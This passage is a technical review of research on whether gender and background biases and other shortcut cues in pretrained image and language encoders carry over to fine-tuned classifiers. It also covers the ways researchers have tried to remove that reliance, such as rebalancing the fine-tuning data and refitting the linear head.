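Wang and Russakovsky's first experiment used the gender encoder and the three controls described earlier. All were ResNet-50s, and fine-tuning changed every layer. The new tasks were to predict 11 facial attributes from CelebA, with 1,024 training portraits for each. For each attribute, they measured the gap in false positive rate between women and men, then compared the gender encoder's gap with the largest gap from any control.

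The classifier built on the gender encoder was more biased than those built on the controls for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but no more biased for the other seven. This is encouraging, because an encoder trained only to recognise gender is an extreme case. But Wang and Russakovsky had kept only attributes that look the same on men and women, which probably made the gender encoder's features less useful for the new tasks.

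### When the encoder's bias carries over

To explain why the four attributes differ from the seven, they looked at how strongly each attribute correlates with gender and how easy it is to see. They measured correlation as the share of women among the people who have the attribute. To measure visibility, which they call salience, they trained a network on portraits in which gender and the attribute always agreed, then tested it on all four combinations of the two to see which it had learned better. Glasses are easy to learn by this measure, and a slightly open mouth is not.

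They ran a regression on 22 observations, including each attribute once at its natural correlation level and once at an artificial level of 80%. The encoder's bias mattered more when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender (a coefficient of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85). It also mattered more when gender was easier to see than the attribute (1.30, from 0.27 to 2.34). The two coefficients are on different scales, so they do not show that correlation matters more than salience. The intervals are wide, so the directions of the effects are more certain than their sizes.

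Wang and Russakovsky also varied the number of target images from 16 to about 130,000. The gender encoder and a control led to equally biased classifiers once there were about 512 target images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender. Earrings had been one of the four affected attributes at 1,024 images, so the division between those four and the other seven is not sharp. An untrained network gave less biased classifiers than either encoder, but they were much less accurate when data were scarce. With all the data, the three starting points gave the same accuracy and bias.

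Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a theoretical reason to expect this convergence. They prove that when the loss of a logistic regression has a minimum, the target data alone determine the final weights in every direction the target inputs span. So if a cue varies independently of the label in the target data, its final weight does not depend on pretraining. But the loss has a minimum only if no classifier can fit the data perfectly, and a ResNet-50 can easily fit 1,024 portraits. This may be why the starting point still matters when there are few images.

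More fine-tuning data does not always help, however. Wang and Russakovsky also pretrained a gender encoder and a control on a different photo collection, then fine-tuned both on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. When they used only the half of COCO in which objects best predict a person's gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images increased the difference in bias between the two encoders. They suggest that the correlation was so strong that relying on it was still useful. When they instead blurred the objects, more images reduced the difference. Extra fine-tuning data therefore seems to help mainly when it includes enough examples that contradict the cue.

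### Changing the mix of training images

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias, using four ordinary encoders and an untrained network. Two of the encoders, MoCo and SimCLR, were self-supervised. Of the other two, one was trained on ImageNet and the other on pictures of places. They fixed the correlation level in the test data at 20% or 80%, with equal numbers of men and women, and varied the level in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

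For eye bags, the test level was 20%, meaning that four in five people with eye bags were men. The classifier built on MoCo was the most accurate and the most biased. The table shows what happened when the researchers made its training data more balanced, either by substituting other portraits or by reweighting the existing ones. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random portrait with eye bags higher than a random one without. A gap of −0.46 means that the false positive rate is 46 percentage points higher for men than for women.

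| Women among training portraits with eye bags | AUC, new portraits | Gap, new portraits | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

With new portraits, the first 10 points removed 41% of the gap without lowering AUC. Twenty points removed 89% of the gap and lowered AUC by 0.03.

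If half of the 1,024 people in the training set have eye bags, raising the level from 20% to 30% takes about 100 new portraits. The builder has to replace 51 men who have eye bags with 51 women who have them, and then replace 51 women without eye bags with 51 men without them to keep the numbers of men and women equal. On the same assumption, the correlation between gender and label falls by a third at 30% and by two thirds at 40%, so the gap shrinks faster than the correlation does.

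Reweighting makes the few women with eye bags count for more without adding new portraits, but it removed only 24% of the gap at 30% and 62% at 40%. Its effect may also fade during training, since the weights stop mattering once a linear classifier can fit every example. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, 2024) reports a related problem with class balancing. Showing rare classes more often, or giving them more weight, could lower worst-group accuracy as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing.

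With only 128 portraits, Wang and Russakovsky needed larger shifts in the correlation level to reduce the gap. On COCO, with 5,000 images, the results were noisier and the initial gaps were much smaller. A chair classifier built on the encoder pretrained on places had an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of −0.024 at a correlation level of 20%. Raising the level to 40% reduced the gap to −0.002 and left the AUC unchanged.

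These results show that the target data can correct a classifier's total bias, but they don't establish how much of that bias was inherited, because the correction experiments had no matched controls like those in the first experiment.

Wang and Russakovsky advise builders to be willing to over-correct, which means making the correlation weaker in the target data than in the data the classifier will be used on. In the eye-bag example, the over-corrected data still has more men than women with eye bags. Going beyond exact balance seems to bring little benefit. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) tested this with a version of CLIP by adjusting the loss instead of the data. A setting of 0 gives the ordinary loss, 1 compensates exactly for the imbalance between groups, and higher values overcompensate. Worst-group accuracy was highest at 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.9 on a third dataset,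 while average accuracy fell steadily as the setting increased.

### Kinds of object missing from pretraining

Wang and Russakovsky also studied what happens when the pretraining data leave out one form of an object. For example, an encoder might be pretrained on images of soap only in pump bottles and then have to recognise bars. They simulated this with 12 pairs of facial attributes, such as blond and brown hair as two forms of "light hair". After fine-tuning on 128 images, the classifier's AUC on the missing form was 0.124 lower than if the pretraining data had included that form. With 1,024 images, the difference was 0.036.

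Raising the missing form's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% made up for the encoder's disadvantage in six of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and in eight with 1,024. The effect was similar with a collection of household objects from around the world. An ImageNet encoder reached 8.4% accuracy when 10% of its 128 fine-tuning images came from this collection, and 21.7% when 20% did. An encoder pretrained on more geographically diverse photographs reached 13.1% with the 10% mix. It might also have improved with the 20% mix, so this comparison does not show that the choice of encoder stops mattering.

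### Why other experiments found that bias survives

Salman and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that biases can persist even when the target data are free of them. Wang and Russakovsky think this is probably because Salman and colleagues froze most of the network. Freezing explains one result, in which balanced data removed the reliance on the yellow square with full fine-tuning but not with frozen features. But Salman and colleagues also found inherited bias in two situations after full fine-tuning, which freezing can't explain.

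In one case, CIFAR-10 classifiers responded to patches that looked like tennis balls, although the target data did not contain that cue. The correction that worked for eye bags requires someone to suspect gender and to know the gender of the person in every portrait. Someone working with images of animals and vehicles would have little reason to balance them for tennis balls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite the tennis-ball result as a case where pretraining harms a classifier's performance on inputs unlike its target data.

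An object's position in the image is another cue that dataset builders seldom think to balance. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) infers that fine-tuned models inherit some reliance on position from ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining still helped overall, because fine-tuned transformers relied on position slightly less than those trained from scratch.

It is harder to explain why an inherited reliance on gender survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced portraits in Salman and colleagues' age experiment. The number of images probably wasn't the problem, since 4,096 had been enough for eye bags even though those data were not balanced. The task may matter more. Wang and Russakovsky excluded age from their attributes because it looks different on men and women, which fits the earlier suggestion that the visible signs of age and gender overlap.

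The two papers also use different standards. Salman and colleagues test whether a biased encoder produces a more biased classifier than an unbiased encoder, so any remaining difference counts as transfer. In the correction experiments, Wang and Russakovsky test whether the gap becomes small while accuracy stays high. A classifier could meet the second standard and still show transfer by the first.

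Evidence from medical images also suggests that balancing the data has limits. *SWiFT* (2025) compared several ways of removing bias from pretrained classifiers. Adding a bias penalty to the loss worked better than balanced data alone.

### Transformers and larger encoders

All of Wang and Russakovsky's experiments used one convolutional architecture, and few researchers have followed them up. A review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), names Salman and colleagues' work as the only research on bias transfer outside language. It overlooks Wang and Russakovsky, but it seems right that there is little work on images. In text, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) similarly found that removing bias from an encoder before fine-tuning did little to reduce later harms. The experiments on image transformers described below bear on the same question,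 but none repeats the comparison between a gender encoder and matched controls.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP transformer to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. They took 32 portraits of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning on these 64 images gave a more robust classifier than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, judged by worst-group accuracy relative to networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

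This is strong evidence that a small, clean dataset can be better than a large, biased one, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning overwrites an inherited bias. Every portrait showed a woman, so the data could not directly correct a response to gender that CLIP already had. The method probably worked because CLIP relied little on gender for this task at the start, and the new data did not teach it to. Salman and colleagues started from encoders with a planted gender bias, and the bias remained after they fine-tuned on women only.

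Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested a cue that was present in the target data. They tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint partly predicted the class, and fine-tuned two pretrained transformers on them. When the tint was random at test time, the pretrained models were hardly more robust than a transformer trained from scratch, after adjusting for differences in ordinary accuracy. Pretraining helped mainly when 90% of the images had their class's tint. In both this experiment and the regression on facial attributes, the starting point mattered more when the correlation was stronger.

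The most recent encoder tested in this way is DINOv3. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on COCO to recognise everyday objects. They compared performance on objects in typical company, such as a dog with a frisbee, and in unusual company, such as a dog with a spoon. They tested on both real photographs and generated scenes, which could show combinations that never occur in COCO. To weaken the link between objects and their usual companions, they pasted extra objects into the training images, either at random or with a preference for unusual combinations. The table gives the drop in F1, a score out of 100 that is lower when a classifier misses objects or raises false alarms.

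| Training method | Overall F1 on COCO | Drop on real photographs | Drop on generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 74.6 | 8.6 | 23.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.9 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, random objects pasted in | 82.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, unusual objects preferred | 82.5 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly reduced the reliance on context in the generated scenes, but changing the training images eliminated it without lowering overall performance. Most of the improvement came from pasting objects into the images, and favoring unusual combinations added little. Pasting had a smaller effect when the encoder stayed frozen.

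The result for generated scenes may be too favourable, because some of the pasted objects were computer-generated. Pasting only objects cut out of real photographs left a drop of 4.3 points. On real photographs, a drop of about 4 points remained with every pasting method, though some of it may be because objects are harder to see beside objects they rarely appear with. As with eye bags, the experiment does not separate what came from pretraining from what the classifier learned on COCO.

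A correlation learned from a very large dataset may take much longer to overwrite. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs and switched between original and balanced data partway through. One of the two biases they measured was a general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of gender. This bias depended mainly on the most recent data, and balancing the data for just the last 10% of training largely corrected it.

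The association between gender and occupation, which is closer to a shortcut, declined only gradually as more of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether those data came first or last. Even the final 10% of training used 100 million pairs, far more than is typically used to fine-tune a classifier. However, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured the associations in CLIP's own predictions, and a classifier fine-tuned for a narrower task might lose them sooner.

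## Whether refitting the linear classifier alone removes the reliance

A classifier may rely on a cue because of the encoder's features or because of how the linear head weights them. To find out which, researchers keep the features fixed and fit a new head on data in which the cue does not predict the label. If the new classifier is robust, the features were already sufficient and the old head had weighted them badly. If it is not robust, the cause is less certain, because the core feature may be missing or mixed up with the cue, or there may be too few balanced examples to fit a head that uses it.

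On the standard image benchmarks, refitting the linear classifier alone removes most of the reliance on shortcuts. It works less well on some harder datasets, and it can't work if the encoder never learned the core feature.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this test into a training method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

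1. Fine-tune a pretrained encoder and a head on the biased target data in the usual way.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Take held-out examples with labels for both class and cue. Keep every example in the smallest group, and pick equally many at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the features of these examples, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
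5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random picks, and average the weights.

Step 3 needs held-out examples. Reusing the training data gave clearly worse results, probably because the fine-tuned network had already memorised the few minority examples in it, so their features no longer revealed the head's mistakes.

The table compares DFR with ordinary training and with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group. Group DRO needs a cue label for every training image, while DFR needs cue labels only for the held-out images. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

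| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

These were among the best results of their time. Worst-group accuracy also rose on two text datasets, by 8.8 and 14.5 points. The loss of average accuracy is expected, since the cue helps on data with the same mix as the training set.

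Kirichenko and colleagues also tested directly whether the biased networks could recognise birds, using birds cut out and placed on plain grey. A network trained on images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. When the background always matched in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on grey, so even a perfect correlation between background and bird had done little damage to the bird features.

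*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same test to examine why group DRO works. In its Waterbirds experiments, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Fitting new heads on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO's advantage therefore came from a better head, with hardly any improvement in the features. Results on the paper's other datasets were similar.

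### Encoders that were never fine-tuned on the target data

These experiments do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because step 1 trains the encoder on the biased target data before anyone refits the head. If DFR succeeds, the encoder may have learned to represent birds and backgrounds separately during pretraining, or only during fine-tuning. The same uncertainty applies to most studies of last-layer retraining. Anyone who builds on frozen features needs to know whether a head trained on balanced data works without step 1.

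Izmailov and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on balanced data using pretrained encoders that had not been fine-tuned. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was 88.2% without fine-tuning and 92.9% with it. For ConvNeXt Large, a more recent convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. But that version has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a network learns features. On CelebA, the best encoder without fine-tuning reached 88.3% and the best fine-tuned one 92.2%. Fine-tuning also improved the features of every network they tried on satellite images and chest X-rays, which look little like ImageNet photographs.

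How well refitting works depends a good deal on the encoder. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds, with various architectures and kinds of pretraining. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy once the head was refitted on balanced data, and the relationship was nearly linear. The same was true on CelebA and the satellite images, but not on the X-rays. With the original heads, many of the Waterbirds networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their ordinary accuracy. A better encoder therefore provides better core features, but a head trained on biased data may not use them.

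They also compared ways of pretraining one architecture, ResNet-50. Pretraining with labels worked best, and three self-supervised methods came close. Starting from random weights was much worse on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and somewhat worse on CelebA.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied how pretrained encoders store the background without fine-tuning. On ResNet-50 features, a head trained on the biased Waterbirds images reached 60.2% worst-group accuracy. A head trained on a similar number of images, with equal numbers of water and land backgrounds, reached 82.9%, so at least 22.7 points of the shortfall came from the head's weights. The 82.9% is lower than the 88.2% above, possibly because they used no penalty on the weights and their balanced data still had fewer waterbirds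 than landbirds.

They then tried to remove the background from the features while still training on biased data. They first ranked individual features by whether each responded more to the bird or to the background. Keeping the 100 most bird-centred of the 2,048 features raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Next, they used bird and background labels to train a linear transformation that splits the features into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A head trained on the bird part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% when it used only the 20 directions in which that part varied most. Most ResNet-50 features thus seem to mix bird and background in a way that a linear transformation can largely undo. With DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, discarding individual features made results worse.

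*A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) has the most recent results on untouched features. It fitted ordinary and balanced heads on frozen DINOv2 encoders of different sizes. The datasets were Waterbirds; two versions of Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dog breeds against varying backgrounds; and two sets of animal photographs from MetaShift, which labels each photograph with its context. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the ordinary head, then with the balanced one, except for the last dataset, where it gives worst-class accuracy.

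| Dataset | Small encoder (21 million parameters) | Largest encoder (1.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 → 90.4 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7 → 74.9 | 77.7 → 89.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0 → 49.9 | 52.4 → 73.9 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0 → 54.5 | 76.8 → 74.2 |
| MetaShift, eight animals | 63.2 → 72.0 | 75.9 → 76.6 |

On Waterbirds, the ordinary head on the largest encoder already does as well as DFR did in 2022. On the harder version of Spawrious, balancing helps a lot but still leaves one group at 73.9%, and on cats and dogs it doesn't help at all. In the eight-animal set, the test contexts never occur in the training data, so balancing the training contexts gives the head no data on how the features respond to new ones.

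Rammohan and colleagues cropped each picture around the regions that received the most attention in a small DINOv2 encoder, then fitted an ordinary head on features of the crops. With the small encoder, this raised worst-group accuracy on cats and dogs from 56.0% to 68.3% without context labels. Removing the surroundings thus helped where refitting the head did not, though cropping also makes the animal larger. On Waterbirds, however, the method gave the small encoder 80.4%, well below the balanced head's 90.4%.

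### Refitting without labels for the cue

DFR requires the cue to be identified and labelled. Whitening removes the head's bias toward high-variance directions without using those labels. A linear head on whitened features is equivalent to a linear head on the original features, so any improvement must come from better weights.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither, and the cue is a negation word such as "never". On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with whitening was 13.5 points higher than with unprocessed features and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation, which gives each feature a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between them. Whitening also brought a statistically significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

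To see how the heads had changed, they divided the variance of each head's score by the sum of the head's squared weights. This ratio, called the Rayleigh quotient, is the variance of the features along the direction the head uses. If a core feature has variance 1 and a cue has variance 25, the quotient is 1 for a head that uses only the core feature and 25 for a head that uses only the cue. On all three datasets, whitening moved the head to directions with much less variance.

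The drop in the quotient follows from the algebra. The gain in worst-group accuracy on the image datasets is more informative, because it indicates that the high-variance directions there had carried much of the cue. On MultiNLI the quotient also fell, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same, so the classifier relied less on high-variance directions without relying less on the cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and that a classifier may need them for some sentence pairs. Whitening therefore works only if the cue has high variance, which someone who doesn't know the cue can't check.

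Holstege and colleagues got similar results with a DINO vision transformer and a newer language model. But they had fine-tuned all their encoders on the biased data, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of pretraining either.

Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but the difference was not significant on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result may depend on how little balanced data was available. The validation set was as biased as the training set and contained only 13 waterbirds on land. A balanced sample could therefore contain at most 52 different images, while the encoder had 2,048 features. With so few images, the choice of head depends heavily on the penalty, and whitening changes how much each head is penalized.

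Other variants identify examples that the original classifier gets wrong. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which Holstege and colleagues also tested, refits the head on held-out data after multiplying each example's weight by e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original classifier assigned to the correct class and γ is a setting. An example the classifier got badly wrong can count several times as much as one it got right. The method uses cue labels only to choose its settings.

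Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe*, use the errors to estimate the cue. For each class, they collect held-out examples that the classifier assigns to it, both correctly and incorrectly. They then search for a small set of directions that preserve these predictions when the features are projected onto them. If the classifier labels both a landbird on water and a real waterbird as "waterbird", the background is a likely shared cue. Finally, they refit the head to have a low loss on the full features and a high loss on the projected ones. However, examples of two classes may also share a core feature, which the method would then suppress.

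All these methods need the cue to vary in the refitting data. Even balanced data may not remove the reliance, as with the planted yellow square.

### Features that a new head cannot separate

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their dataset have a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones do. They pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the original images and refitted its head.

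| Group | Accuracy, original head | Accuracy, new head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%, where the worst group is the one on which the original classifier was least accurate. Worst-group accuracy usually means a classifier's own lowest accuracy on any group, which for the new head is 77.7%, on benign lesions without a patch. The new head classifies many more of these lesions as malignant than the original did, and overall accuracy falls from 90.1% to 87.4%.

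These results are limited evidence about the patches, because the pasted patches did not seem to mislead the original classifier. It was about as accurate on malignant lesions with a pasted patch as on those without one. With the new head, accuracy is higher on lesions with patches than on those without, in both classes. One explanation is that the head learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since the data used to refit it contained both.

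Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch or the edges of the picture. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. The new head still used some of these mixed features, although 96% of its weights were zero. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate, so this evidence is only suggestive. It fits Darbinyan and colleagues' finding that hardly any individual features in DINOv2 belonged clearly to the bird or the background.

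In the same study, DFR also left some reliance on the background in Waterbirds. With the original head, accuracy was 13.1 points lower for landbirds on water than on land, and 23.7 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water. The new head reduced these gaps to 4.2 and 2.5 points.

Refitting the head failed more clearly in an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues on texture, which used an ImageNet encoder without further fine-tuning. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. When texture and shape pointed to different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 went by shape in 21.4% of the cases in which it chose either. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new head on a version of ImageNet in which artistic styles replace the natural textures, and this raised the share to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Refitting the head thus achieved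 about a fifth of the increase that training the whole network did, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. The reliance on texture seems to lie mostly in the encoder's features.

### When the encoder has not learned the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half (the cue) and a car or truck in the bottom half (the core feature). When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new head trained on balanced data could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without digits. It could not do so when the digit always matched, but with easier core features, such as a coat or a dress, the new head did well even then.

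*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a cue can keep a network from learning a core feature it would otherwise learn. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. No weighted sum of the inputs can compute the XOR, so the network has to construct it in its hidden layer. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

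The network has one hidden layer and starts from small random weights. Without the cue, it can learn XOR from a number of examples proportional to d, ignoring powers of log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the cue is present and λ is much smaller than 1/log d, training on this many examples can leave the network entirely dependent on the cue. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples.

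The cue dominates because its weights grow large first. The weights on the cue and on the XOR feature both grow exponentially at the start, but the cue predicts the label on its own, so its weights receive much larger initial updates. Soon the majority examples have such large margins that they no longer strengthen the XOR feature, and the minority examples are too rare to make up for this.

The theorem is about the network's own predictions, but its conditions also imply that a new head would fail. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Here the weight on the cue is so dominant that, for nearly all inputs, the cue alone determines which units are active. Once the cue's value is fixed, any combination of the active units is a weighted sum of the other inputs, which cannot compute XOR.

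The proof covers only correlations that become nearly perfect as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated weaker correlations with d = 100, and the network did eventually learn XOR. Some hidden units specialised in it while others kept the cue. They see this as support for DFR, since a new head can give more weight to the XOR units.

They also analyse a simplified model of a single hidden unit, in which the cue's weight first settles at a fixed value. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

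2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the cue, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes about 32 times as long to overtake the cue when 0.1% of examples contradict the cue as when 10% do. A short training run could therefore leave the core feature unlearned even though the data contain some minority examples.

The theorem assumes a network that starts from random weights, so it describes pretraining better than fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, the encoder has already learned about birds from ImageNet before it is trained on biased backgrounds, which may be why a new head does so well there. If a cue had almost always accompanied a class in the source data, the encoder might lack the core feature. A head fitted on balanced data could not then use that feature, and the builder would have to train the encoder as well.

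## Experiments on language models

When two properties of a text predict the label equally well, classifiers built on a pretrained language model tend to rely on the same one each time. A linear probe mostly relies on the property that changes the model's internal features more. With full fine-tuning, the ranking of properties is partly different, and the person training the model can more easily influence which one it relies on.

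A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language. Text suits experiments on shortcuts because researchers can easily produce passages that combine almost any two features. They can make two features coincide in all the training passages, then separate them at test time to see which one the classifier learned.

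### Early evidence on what text models prefer

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues tried to explain why classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained language models often behaved as if they lacked detailed grammatical information that probes could recover from the same models. One such classifier, built on Google's BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, would accept that "The lawyer followed the judge" implies "The judge followed the lawyer." The two sentences contain the same words, and in the training data, the answer for such pairs was usually yes.

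They hypothesized that whether a classifier adopts the core feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract compared with the cue, and on how much evidence against the cue the training data contain. They measured ease of extraction as the number of bits needed to send someone the labels of a dataset in batches, when both sides already have the texts and the pretrained model. After each batch, both sides train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately therefore takes few bits.

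They first trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the cue. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network ignored the cue once 0.1% of the training sequences had a 2 without a 1. In another task, the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which required about 1,000 times as many bits as the cue. The network kept relying on the cue in that task even when a large share of the training sequences contradicted it.

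Lovering and colleagues next fine-tuned released language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule (the core feature) and a cue. In one combination, verbs had to agree with their subjects, and the grammatical sentences also had a singular noun just before the verb. For each combination, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the classifier became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the cue, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 (another Google model) and between −0.50 and −0.74 for three other networks.

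Lovering and colleagues point out that this correlation does not establish cause and effect, since combinations that differ in ease of extraction may differ in other ways too. The correlation also comes from comparing different features on the same pretrained model, so it doesn't show that different pretraining would have led the model to rely on a different feature.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining data in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the released version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each one on sentences in which a grammatical feature, such as a main verb ending in "-ing", always accompanied a surface feature, such as the word "the". In the test sentences, only one of the two features was present.

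Most of these models could learn either feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. When both features predicted it, the models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining generally followed the surface feature. Only the released model favored the grammatical feature with any consistency, and even it often followed the surface feature. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer contradicting examples to abandon the surface feature. With 1 billion words, they switched to the grammatical feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training sentences contradicted the surface feature. With 10 million or 100 million words, they switched between 0.3% and 1%, and with 1 million words, the switch was incomplete even at 1%.

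This is closer to a demonstration of inheritance, because the fine-tuning data stayed the same while the starting model changed. But the comparison is imperfect because the models were not all the same size and the released one had also learned from other kinds of text. Warstadt and colleagues also found that the type of surface feature mattered. The models strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar but rarely relied on sentence length.

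*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' account to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples, and reports a similar bias towards features that are easier to extract.

### A single strength for each feature

In 2026, researchers ran such contests on a much larger scale, with 37 features. These included a passage's language, its tone, whether it contains code, whether it makes false claims, and artificial marks such as a random string of characters. The features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build suitable passages for 663 of them. Each of those pairs can agree in two ways (for example, Spanish can go with code or with prose), which makes 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended properties.

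The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters. For the probe, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in each passage and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. For full fine-tuning, they added a question after each passage asking whether the passage belonged to category X or Y, and trained all the model's weights so that it answered with the correct letter.

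One contest sets language against code:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, labelled X | Test: X if the classifier follows language, Y if it follows code |
| English | Test: Y if the classifier follows language, X if it follows code | Training, labelled Y |

The margin of the contest is the log-odds in favour of language, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier favours X with log-odds of 8 on Spanish prose and Y with log-odds of 6 on English code. Language then wins by (8 + 6)/2 = 7, which corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1. The margin is negative if code wins. Language won the actual contest when the researchers fine-tuned the model.

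They then gave each feature a single strength, chosen so that the expected margin is a simple difference:

margin of A over B = strength of A − strength of B.

This resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 2, the predicted margin would be 7. A feature with a strength of 5 should then beat code by 3 and lose to language by 4. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change them.

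To test whether 37 strengths were enough to describe 663 pairs, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths on the rest, and predicted the missing margin. For probes, the predictions explained 85% of the variance in margins (R²) and gave the right winner in 96.5% of pairs. For fine-tuning, the figures were 74% and 92.4%. Length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner hardly better than chance, so they are unlikely to be hidden causes.

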